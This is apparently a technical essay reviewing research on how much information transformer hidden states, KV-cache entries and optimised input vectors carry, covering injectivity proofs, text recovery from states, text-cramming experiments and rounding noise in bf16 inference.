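Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech from the vectors of BERT, an older language model from Google. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that because BERT computes those vectors from the sentence, they contain no more information about the grammar than the sentence does. The paper concludes that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

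### The entropy of one cache entry

A cache entry in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 1,048,576 bits. If a receiver already has the entries for all earlier positions, the next one adds very little. Write $KV_i$ for the entry at position $i$ and $t_i$ for the token there. Magarshak proves that

$$H(KV_i \mid KV_{<i}) \le H(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

The proof first shows that the earlier entries reveal the earlier tokens. The keys in layer 1 depend only on a token's embedding and its position, and in practice no two tokens have the same keys there, so someone with the weights can look up which token produced them. Given the earlier tokens, the new entry is a function of $t_i$ alone, so it can't be more uncertain than $t_i$. The new entry also reveals $t_i$, so the two sides are equal, as Magarshak notes later in the paper.

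Averaged over a text, the right-hand side is the base-2 logarithm of the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Magarshak takes 10 to 20 as typical for fluent English, which gives 3.3 to 4.3 bits per cache entry. The figure is lower when the model predicts the text better. R1-Distill-1.5B's solutions to school word problems averaged 0.81 bits per token, so each new cache entry also added 0.81 bits on average.

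Magarshak derives very large compression ratios from the bound. TurboQuant, a recent method for shrinking caches, uses about 3 bits to store each number. For a model with 80 layers and 64 key-value heads per layer, that comes to 3.93 million bits per token. Dividing this by the bound of 4.3 bits gives a ratio of about 914,000.

These ratios aren't usable memory savings, because a system that stores only 4.3 bits per position has stored just the text in a well-compressed form. To recover the keys and values, it has to run the model over the text again, which is the work the cache exists to avoid. Uncompressed token IDs would serve the same purpose at 17 bits each, about four times the bound.

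Magarshak's own scheme predicts each cache entry as an average over the possible next tokens and stores only the difference between the prediction and the actual entry. Computing this average exactly would take one forward pass per vocabulary item, or 128,256 passes per position for Llama-3.1-8B. Magarshak suggests averaging over the 20 most likely tokens instead, which still takes 20 passes, and the system must repeat them whenever it reads the entry. The paper measures neither compression nor speed.

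### Recovering the text from the states

A function of the text might also lose some of the information in it. The sum of two numbers is a function of them, but a sum of 8 could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. Parts of a transformer lose information in this way. Normalization discards a vector's overall scale, and attention replaces many vectors with an average.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the whole model is nevertheless injective with probability one, meaning that no two different texts have the same final hidden state at their last token. The theorem applies to transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, under three assumptions. Every component must be real-analytic, which roughly means smooth enough for a power series to describe it near any point. The initial weights must be drawn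 from a continuous distribution. Training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

To see why, take two different texts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic, so either it is zero everywhere or its zeros form a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the texts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the texts first differ at some early position, for instance, they set an attention head to copy information from that position into the last state. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision between $s$ and $s'$, and because there are only finitely many pairs of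 texts, the same is true for all pairs together. Gradient steps can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either.

Someone could still build a collision on purpose by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Any two texts that differ only in those tokens would then have identical hidden states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six models, counting two states as a collision if they were within a millionth of each other. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a harder test, they appended every possible token to each of the ten texts with the closest states, and again found no collisions. For Gemma 3 1B, this test covered 343 billion pairs.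 The tests show that the states of ordinary texts are well separated, but they cover a tiny fraction of possible texts. Llama-3.1-8B has about 3.5 × 10²⁵ possible texts of just five tokens, so the claim about all texts depends on the proof.

Injectivity means that someone can in principle recover the text, and the same paper's SIPIT algorithm does so. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states of every position at one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one of them reproduces that state. After finding the first token, it uses that token to find the second in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. In the worst case it tries the entire vocabulary at each position, but it usually needs far fewer attempts because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On a version of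 Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens each, after trying about 270 candidates per position on average.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses GPT-2 to test a variant that searches among continuous vectors and chooses a token only at the end of each search. At its most thorough setting, the variant recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster.

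Both methods have one full vector for each token they identify. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 65,536 bits for each 17-bit choice. The theorem, however, is about the last state alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### Where finite precision breaks the theorem

The theorem treats hidden states as vectors of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. At 16 bits per number, Llama-3.1-8B can produce at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors, and the possible texts outnumber them once the texts are longer than about 3,862 tokens. Beyond that length, some texts must share a vector, and no algorithm can determine from the vector which of them the model was given. Llama-3.1-8B accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length there are, on average, more than $2^{2{,}100{,}000}$ possible texts per possible vector.

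Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, though. If ordinary text carries about 1 bit per token, there are only about $2^n$ likely texts of $n$ tokens, so two of them are guaranteed to share a hidden state only once $n$ exceeds about 65,000. The limit also applies only to a single vector. A receiver with the states of all positions never reaches it, because each new token adds another 65,536 bits of storage.

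Collisions can start much earlier if the model uses only a small part of the available patterns. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested for collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, using texts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web pages. No two last-token states were the same at 16 bits per number, or after every number was rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided, mostly in the deeper layers.

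The rounding method is a likely cause of those collisions. It used one step size for a whole layer, set by the largest number in any state, so a few very large numbers could make the steps too coarse for all the others. Von Strauss acknowledges this and suggests that separate scales would do better. A shortage of capacity can't be the cause, because even at 4 bits per number, a vector has 16,384 bits, and 17 bits are enough to give each of 100,000 texts its own label.

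von Strauss also derives how fine the steps must be to guarantee that texts stay distinct. With a step size of $\delta$, rounding shifts each number by at most $\delta/2$, so it shifts a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states at a distance $m$ can't meet if each of them moves by less than $m/2$. There are therefore no collisions as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

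where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two states. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so the steps must be smaller than a sixty-fourth of that distance. Nikolaou and colleagues also report that quantization causes no collisions, but they quantized the model's weights and not its hidden states, so their result doesn't conflict with the 1,713 pairs.

### What the receiver may be missing

A hidden state adds no information for a receiver who has the text, the weights and enough time to run the model, but many receivers lack at least one of these.

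Suppose one model has read a contract and another has not. The first model's hidden states depend on the contract, so sending them to the second model can give it new information, up to the entropy of the contract. Sending the contract itself would provide at least as much information, but a hidden-state vector might be shorter or more convenient to send.

Ordinary sampled text can also reveal hidden context. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prompted a model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. They prove that, of all possible prompts, the true one gives the lowest expected loss on the resulting data, because the loss is a cross-entropy and is lowest when a candidate prompt leads to the same predictions as the true one. From 10,000 samples per animal, their search method found a prompt that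 named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

A receiver with different weights can't compute the sender's hidden states, even from the same text. For this receiver, $H(h \mid S)$ is greater than zero, and the vector can convey information in the sender's weights that the receiver's lack, such as a fact from documents found only in the sender's training data. But without the sender's weights, the receiver may also be unable to interpret the vector, and measuring how well it can requires experiments in which models exchange messages.

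In the remaining case, the receiver has the text and the weights but hasn't done the computation. Shannon's theory treats this receiver as if it already knew everything that follows from the text.

### Usable information

Factoring shows what that account leaves out. Suppose someone picks a prime $p$ at random from the 16 primes between 101 and 179, multiplies it by a much larger prime $q$, and announces the product, $N$ = 14,347,873. $N$ has only one prime factorization, so it determines $p$, and a receiver who knows $N$ has all 4 bits of Shannon information about $p$.

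Now suppose the receiver can use $N$ only by dividing it by candidates for $p$, and has time for $k$ divisions. The chance of finding $p$ is $k/16$. Otherwise $16-k$ candidates remain, all equally likely. The receiver's average gain in bits is

$$4 - \left(1 - \tfrac{k}{16}\right)\log_2(16-k)$$

| Divisions the receiver has time for | Shannon information about $p$ (bits) | Information the receiver can use (bits) |
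|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |

If the sender adds that $p$ is 137, the receiver has all 4 bits at once and can find $q$ with a single division. The hint contains no Shannon information beyond what was in $N$, but it saves the receiver up to 15 divisions.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that a receiver is able to carry out, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that method $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the average surprisal under the best of these methods:

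$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. In the factoring example, $\mathcal{V}$ contains the methods that need at most $k$ divisions, and the last column of the table lists $I_{\mathcal{V}}(N \to p)$.

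Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the subject of the message. For a reader who can't break the cipher, decryption raises the usable information about the subject from almost none to a great deal.

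Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that processing only makes existing information more usable and that the inequality still holds. The inequality does hold, since it concerns Shannon information. But the choice between these descriptions makes no practical difference to someone who has to act on a message.

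The permissions experiment with Qwen2.5-14B is an example of this in a language model. The event log fully determined the current permissions, so the list that ordinary code computed from it added no Shannon information. The model still answered far better with that list than with its own record.

Processing can also make information harder to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a newer theory of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. One of its examples is the pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Someone with the seed can compute the whole sequence, but someone without it can predict practically none of it. The information in a hidden state could be similarly hard to use. The injectivity theorem implies that the state identifies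 the text, but not that another model, or even a later layer of the same model, can easily extract anything from it.

### Vectors fed back without sampling

Some designs skip the draw and feed the last hidden state back into the first layer as the next input. Given a prompt $P$, the first such vector is a function of $P$, the second is a function of $P$ and the first vector, and so on. Together they satisfy

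$$H(v_1, \dots, v_m \mid P) = 0$$

A thousand hidden-state vectors take up 65.5 million bits in Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompt and the weights determine all of them. Sampling tokens adds bits, but these come only from the sampler's randomness and contain nothing new about the correct answer. For an observer who has the prompt and the weights, hidden states and greedily decoded tokens both carry zero bits, so the 3,860-to-1 ratio between their sizes has no meaning.

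So if feeding vectors back helps a model, the benefit must be computational. A result from layer 32 gives layer 1 usable information, just as the value of $p$ gives usable information to a receiver with no time to divide.

The width of the channel can matter when a model has to carry intermediate results from one forward pass to the next. Suppose a calculation has an intermediate result of 200 digits. The prompt determines the result, so its entropy given the prompt is zero, but a layer that can't compute it still has to receive about 664 bits. At three digits per token, writing the result out takes 67 tokens and as many forward passes. A vector with a raw capacity of 65,536 bits can hold all 200 digits at once, if the model has learned to write them into the vector and read them out. Even then, the extra capacity saves passes only if the model can compute many digits in a single pass. If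 its 32 layers can produce only three new digits per pass, the model still needs 67 passes with either vectors or tokens.

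## How much text can be packed into one vector?

A vector can carry 200 digits from one pass to the next only if the model can read them back out. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a model can read out of a single vector. In the best result, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector of 4,096 numbers.

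The researchers found that vector by adjusting its numbers up to thousands of times for each text, not by having the model read the book. They put it where a token's embedding would normally go, so their result shows what a model can decode from its input. It doesn't measure the hidden states that the model computes while it works, which could hold far less text in readable form.

### The search

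The researchers froze the weights of the model and placed a vector $m$, filled with random numbers, in front of a text $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The model then predicted each token from $m$ and the tokens before it. The loss is the total surprisal:

$$L(m) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid m, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the 4,096 numbers would affect the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats. The search stopped when the model predicted every token correctly, or after 5,000 steps. Every text needed its own search, which took 10 to 20 minutes on one A100 (a data-centre graphics chip) for the larger models and longer texts. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same method as adding a new token to the vocabulary and training only its embedding.

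Kuratov and colleagues tested old books, which the models may have seen in training, fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. They counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at lengths up to 1,568 tokens for both books and fan fiction, and up to 792 for random words. Having seen the books therefore doesn't seem to have helped. The next length they tried for books was 2,048 tokens, so the limit could be somewhat above 1,568.

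Some of the credit belongs to the model, which can predict a good deal of English without any vector. Information gain leaves that part out. It is the number of bits by which the vector lowers the model's total surprisal at the text:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log_2 p(t_i \mid m, t_{<i}) - \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

If the model gives a word a probability of 1/16 without the vector and 1/2 with it, that word adds 4 − 1 = 3 bits to the gain. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the gain is usable information for a receiver that can predict only by running this model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words.

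The gain is capped at a roughly fixed number of bits. If a text's total surprisal was below the cap, the model reproduced the text perfectly. If it was above, the vector still lowered the total by about the capped amount. A cap of 4,866 bits covers about 1,620 tokens at 3 bits each or 810 at 6 bits, which is roughly the difference between the books and the random words.

### What share of the capacity is that?

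Kuratov and colleagues calculate the share of the vector's capacity that is used in tokens. By the raw count, the vector has room for 3,862 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B predicted on average 1,094 more book tokens correctly with the vector than without it, or 28% of that capacity. In bits, the share is 4,866 out of 65,536, or 7.4%, which is about 1.2 bits for each 16-bit number in the vector.

The token figure is higher because it counts every extra token as the full 16.97 bits. Dividing 4,866 bits by 1,094 tokens gives only 4.4 bits per extra token, since the model could already partly predict the text. The token figure also depends heavily on the text. For random words, the gain is 623 tokens, so the token share drops from 28% to 16%, while the share in bits only drops from 7.4% to 6.9%.

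Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Progressive Cramming* that bits are the better unit. They packed texts one token at a time and recorded how many search steps each new token took. Less predictable tokens took more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between surprisal and steps for Llama-3.1-8B, and the tokens' position in the text did not explain this. In another test, they gave a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text that the vector did not have to encode, and the information gain stayed at about 1,200 bits.

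The bit figure also has a weakness, because it depends on how confident the model is. When Tarasov and colleagues computed the loss at a temperature of 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B packed 1,557 tokens but gained only 2,141 bits, compared with 1,424 tokens and 4,644 bits at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the correct token still had the highest score at every position, so always picking the top token reproduced the text, but the other tokens kept a good share of the probability. Comparisons in bits are therefore only reliable between vectors found by the same kind of search.

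A packed vector with 4,866 bits holds as much information as about 287 tokens at full capacity. The equivalent for a book is higher, at 1,568 tokens, because book tokens carry only about 3 bits each for this model. Both figures are well below the 3,860 tokens of the raw comparison, and 287 is less than a tenth of it.

Kuratov and colleagues point out that the vector takes up more space than the 1,568 tokens do as plain characters. Arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to encode text as a short string of bits, shrinks their book texts almost sevenfold, even with the small model Pythia-160M. But a language model can't take such a string as input in place of an embedding.

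Part of the unused capacity goes to duplicates. If $2^k$ vectors all decode to the same text, $k$ bits of the raw capacity can't be used to distinguish texts. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same 64-token passage from different random starting points, they got very different vectors, often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Tarasov and colleagues found the same in longer texts. Their searches began at the same point and differed only in step size, yet the solutions were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point.

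### Other models and more vectors

Packing works in smaller models too, and in Mamba, a type of model that replaces attention with a running state of fixed size. The last column is the information gain for books divided by the raw capacity at 16 bits per number:

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Book tokens | Random-word tokens | Information gain, books (bits) | Share of raw capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
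| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 2.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 | 1,901 | 5.8% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 7.4% |

Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing information gains between models with different vocabularies. But Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B have vocabularies of the same size and equally wide vectors, and OLMo-1B gains more than twice as many bits. The researchers suspect that the older models make less use of their vectors because of how they were trained.

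Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, which is 88% of 16 times what it reproduced from one. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly the 2,048 tokens it can process at once. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors, but they didn't test anything near that length.

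Tarasov and colleagues also tried giving the model a separate trainable vector at every layer, which is closer to a key-value cache entry. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and its limit rose about tenfold, from 402 tokens to about 4,096. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192 tokens perfectly, and the next length they tried, 16,384, didn't fit in memory.

### Reproducing the text without help

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 99% accuracy by teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it got some of them wrong. In ordinary generation, however, the model has to continue from its own output, so a single early mistake can cause errors in everything after it.

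Tarasov and colleagues repeated the search with 1,568-token texts and Llama-3.1-8B. With teacher forcing, the model got 99.1% of the tokens right. When it generated the text itself, only 0.4% matched, because the first and second tokens were wrong in all 50 texts. Another run reached 99.96% with teacher forcing, but when the model generated the text itself, 40% of the tokens matched on average, and this share varied widely between texts.

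Their progressive method removes the 1% allowance. It searches for a vector that produces the first token, starts from that vector to find one that produces the first two, and so on. It stops when it can't fit another token within a set number of steps. On average, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens with every prediction correct, and an information gain of 4,391 bits, or 6.7% of the raw capacity. These corrected figures are not much lower than the original ones.

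Free generation recovered only about 68.5% of the tokens, although it should reproduce the text exactly when every prediction is correct. The search accepts a token as soon as it has the highest score, even by a tiny margin. Generating one token at a time adds the same numbers in a different order than processing the whole text at once, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token scores highest. Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost tokens by making generation follow the same order of operations as the search.

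The alternative is to require a clear lead for every token, which reduces capacity. Among the settings tried for Llama-3.1-8B, the most tokens that ordinary generation reproduced perfectly was 843, about half of what the same search found without the requirement. Shao and colleagues had to make a similar trade when they used 128 numbers to store four tokens that would have fitted into ten numbers. A receiver whose arithmetic differs slightly from the sender's would need this kind of safety margin.

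These counts also depend on how good the search is. Tarasov and colleagues raised the average to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits by adding a loss term that keeps the hidden states in the first four layers close to those for the uncompressed text. The 5,605 bits are 8.6% of the vector's raw capacity, or about 1.4 bits per number. A better search might find more, so all these results are lower limits on what the model can decode.

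### What a packed vector does to the model

If a packed vector gave the model the same information as the text, the model should be able to answer questions about the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this first with HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. They packed each description into a vector and put it in front of the description, so the model still had the full text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 40.8%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it dropped from 63.5% to 43.3%. Guessing would give about 25% on either test.

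They also tested SmolLM2-1.7B with the vector in place of the text. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 34.6%, so the model could still use some of the content. On ARC-Easy, it fell from 68.7% to 30.9%. These figures cover only vectors from which the model could reproduce the whole text under teacher forcing, so the drops aren't due to text missing from the vector.

The damage was worst when the model had to write its answer. Llama-3.1-8B normally scores 63.2% on MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, when the prompt includes five solved examples. With only the examples packed into a vector, it scored 48.1%. With the question packed as well, it scored 0% and didn't produce any answers in a valid format. A random vector in the same place lowered the score only to 62.7%.

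The zero is less surprising given that the search optimizes the vector to make the model output the prompt, which is a different task from answering the question. The drop on HellaSwag is harder to explain, because the model only had to rate continuations of a text that was still in its context.

To find out where the disruption happens, Tarasov and colleagues stopped chosen layers from attending to the vector. Blocking the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the packed text. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. The late layers attend most to the vector, yet blocking any one of them changed little. So the early layers both read the packed text and cause the disruption. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting a text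 without giving it content it can use flexibly.

### The same vector holds more for a deeper model

How much text can be recovered from a vector also depends on the model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them to repair the cut, and ran the progressive search on them. From one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 for the full 32-layer model. The vector has 4,096 numbers in every case, so its raw capacity stays the same, but the extra layers let the model decode more of it.

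Capacity mostly rose with depth in the other models too. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception, with a capacity of 455 tokens using its first eight layers and 335 using all 24. The researchers also compared three SmolLM2 models of different widths, each cut to eight layers. Capacity was 42 tokens at a width of 576, about 85 at 960 and 429 at 2,048, so it grew tenfold while the width grew 3.6-fold. A wider model also has more weights in every layer, which probably helps it decode.

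### Reading out a whole text in one pass

In all these experiments the model unpacks its vector slowly, with one forward pass per token, and can use the tokens it has already produced. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, asked whether it could produce the whole text in a single pass. They used two trained vectors, $e$ and $m$, and gave a frozen model the input

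$$[e, m, m, \dots, m]$$

with as many positions as the text has tokens. The output at each position should be the token that belongs there. Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of natural text this way, or 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99% of them correct. No correct tokens are supplied in this set-up, so the problem with teacher forcing doesn't arise.

One vector repeated at every position failed even on texts of two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the two vectors have different roles, and that one may serve as a neutral target for attention. The failure also follows from how Llama models encode position, which is only in the queries and keys. If all the input vectors are the same, all the values are the same too, so their weighted average is the same whatever the attention weights. Every position then has the same hidden state and predicts the same token. A different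 vector at the start allows the hidden states to differ, because the attention weight on it can vary with position.

For natural text, two vectors often yielded about half as much information in one pass as in step-by-step generation, and in some cases only a fifth. The two methods were much closer for random words. This would make sense if the single pass does worse mainly because it can't use the preceding tokens, which help little in predicting random words. The single pass was 279 times faster on average.

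The 200-digit number from the earlier example takes up 67 tokens, and a model of this size can evidently read out several times that many in one pass. However, it reads them from vectors that a search has fitted to it. To pass on an intermediate result, a model has to produce the vector itself.

### Encoders that write the vector in one pass

A trained encoder produces its own vectors, so it can process a new text without a search. *When Less is More* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one language model turns a text of $L$ tokens into $M$ vectors and another turns the vectors back into text. Training penalizes any departure from the original wording. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression of such systems at about ten tokens per vector, less than a hundredth of what their search achieved.

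Recent encoders are more accurate, but their compression is still modest. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) built one from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The lower layers encode the text as 256 vectors, and the upper layers decode it. The encoder reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, while an older one with 7 billion parameters reproduced 13.4% with the same number of vectors. In a simpler version of the new encoder, the share of perfect copies fell from 92.8% with 256 vectors to 34.4% with 128 and zero with 64.

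At four tokens per vector, the encoder stores at most about 69 bits in a vector of 896 numbers, which has room for 14,336 bits. The choice of layer also matters, since the simpler version worked best with vectors from layer 15 of 24 and made no perfect copies with vectors from layer 3.

Allowing some errors makes higher ratios possible. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports 98.4% precision for texts of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens compressed into 64 vectors, which is nearly 20 tokens per vector. With 32 vectors, precision fell to 93.3%. If precision here means the share of correct tokens, 98.4% corresponds to about 20 errors in each text.

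*CoRoVA* (2025), which presents a code-completion system, tried to close the gap by training an encoder on the vectors that the search finds, but the encoder could only memorize a small set of examples. The same text could be packed into vectors that were far apart, and a small change to a vector often made it decode to a completely different text. Mezentsev and Oseledets are more hopeful about their one-pass vectors, because they could connect different vectors for the same text by gently curved paths along which the text stayed readable.

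Tarasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for structure that all texts share. They restricted the packed vectors of 50 texts to a common set of 256 directions learned from those texts. SmolLM2-1.7B still packed 742 tokens per text, but it packed fewer than nine tokens per text when they used the same directions for 50 new texts.

A search can test thousands of candidate vectors on the model that will read them, and correct each one. An encoder produces its vector in a single attempt, as does a model that sends its hidden states to another model or feeds them back to itself. For those uses, the few tokens per vector that encoders achieve are a closer comparison than the 1,568 tokens reached by search, although ordinary hidden states aren't trained to store text for later recovery.

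## How much of an ordinary hidden state is signal?

An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 65,536 bits, and how many of them are worth sending depends on how exact a copy the receiver needs. A copy accurate to within the model's own rounding noise takes at most about 25,000 bits. A copy good enough for predicting the next few tokens takes far fewer, about 2,500 in one smaller model. The methods behind these figures measure different things, and none gives a complete count.

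### Rounding noise in the last bits

Llama-3.1-8B normally runs in bf16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two), and seven hold the mantissa (the binary digits after the leading 1). The format has 128 values from each power of two up to the next, so values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2 but 2 apart between 256 and 512. The older fp16 format has three more mantissa bits and three fewer exponent bits, so its steps are an eighth the size but its range is much smaller.

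With such coarse steps, the order of additions affects the result. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that chips add long sums in a different order when the batch size changes. The same text can therefore produce slightly different hidden states depending on what other users send at the same time.

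*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these differences in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models by running the same short texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bf16, changing the batch size typically moved Llama's hidden state at the end of the prompt by 1.3% of its length. In fp16 the shift was 0.17%, about an eighth as much, as expected from fp16's three extra mantissa bits. At 32 bits per number, at least 99.9% of the prompt states were bit-for-bit identical. In both 16-bit formats, individual numbers differed by two to four steps, so their last one or two bits aren't reproducible.

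Treating the second run as a noisy copy of the first gives a rough limit on how much survives. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, an error of 1.3% leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{0.013^2}\right) \approx 6.3 \text{ bits}$$

per number, or about 25,700 bits for the whole vector. Most of the other ten bits per number are exponent bits, which let the format represent anything from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, although a hidden state uses only a small part of that range. The calculation assumes that the noise is proportional to the signal in every direction. Khatri's data roughly support this, since the directions in which states vary most also had the most noise. It also assumes that the 4,096 numbers vary independently, which they don't, so 25,700 is a generous upper limit.

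Whether the noise matters depends on the task. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, then applied the probes to states from runs with other batch sizes and formats. Only 0.076% of the classifications changed for states at the end of the prompt.

The model's own choice of token is more sensitive. A new batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, averaged over the three models, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the runs had diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top token's probability in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points in bf16, and 0.04 to 0.07 in fp16. A shift of half a point can change the chosen token only if two candidates are almost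 equally likely, but one changed token can alter everything after it. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which reviews this work, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings, even with greedy decoding. The last bits therefore affect the output as random noise, not as information about the problem.

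### How many bits for a given error?

Rate-distortion theory makes the dependence on accuracy exact. Suppose the coordinates of a vector are independent and Gaussian, coordinate $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the receiver tolerates a mean squared error of up to $D$ in each coordinate. The smallest number of bits that will do is

$$R(D) = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D}\right)$$

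Engineers call this allocation of bits reverse water-filling, with $D$ as the water level. As *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) explains, a coordinate with variance below $D$ gets no bits. The receiver fills in the coordinate's average value, so the error equals the coordinate's variance. Among coordinates with variance above $D$, those with higher variance get more bits.

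A vector with 4,096 coordinates, as many as a Llama-3.1-8B state has, might have 100 coordinates with a variance of 100 and 3,996 with a variance of 1. At $D = 1$, only the 100 large coordinates need bits, 3.32 each or 332 in total, and the copy misses 29% of the total variance. At $D = 0.1$, each large coordinate needs 4.98 bits and each small one 1.66, or about 7,135 in total, and the copy misses 2.9%. Reducing the error tenfold takes more than 21 times as many bits, mostly because the small coordinates now need some too. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 6,803 bits, with no limit, so the number of bits in a vector of real numbers is undefined until someone specifies the error.

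A Gaussian takes the most bits to encode of any distribution with the same variances, so the formula gives an upper limit for real hidden states. A receiver who has the model's weights may need far fewer bits, since they can recompute the state from the text alone.

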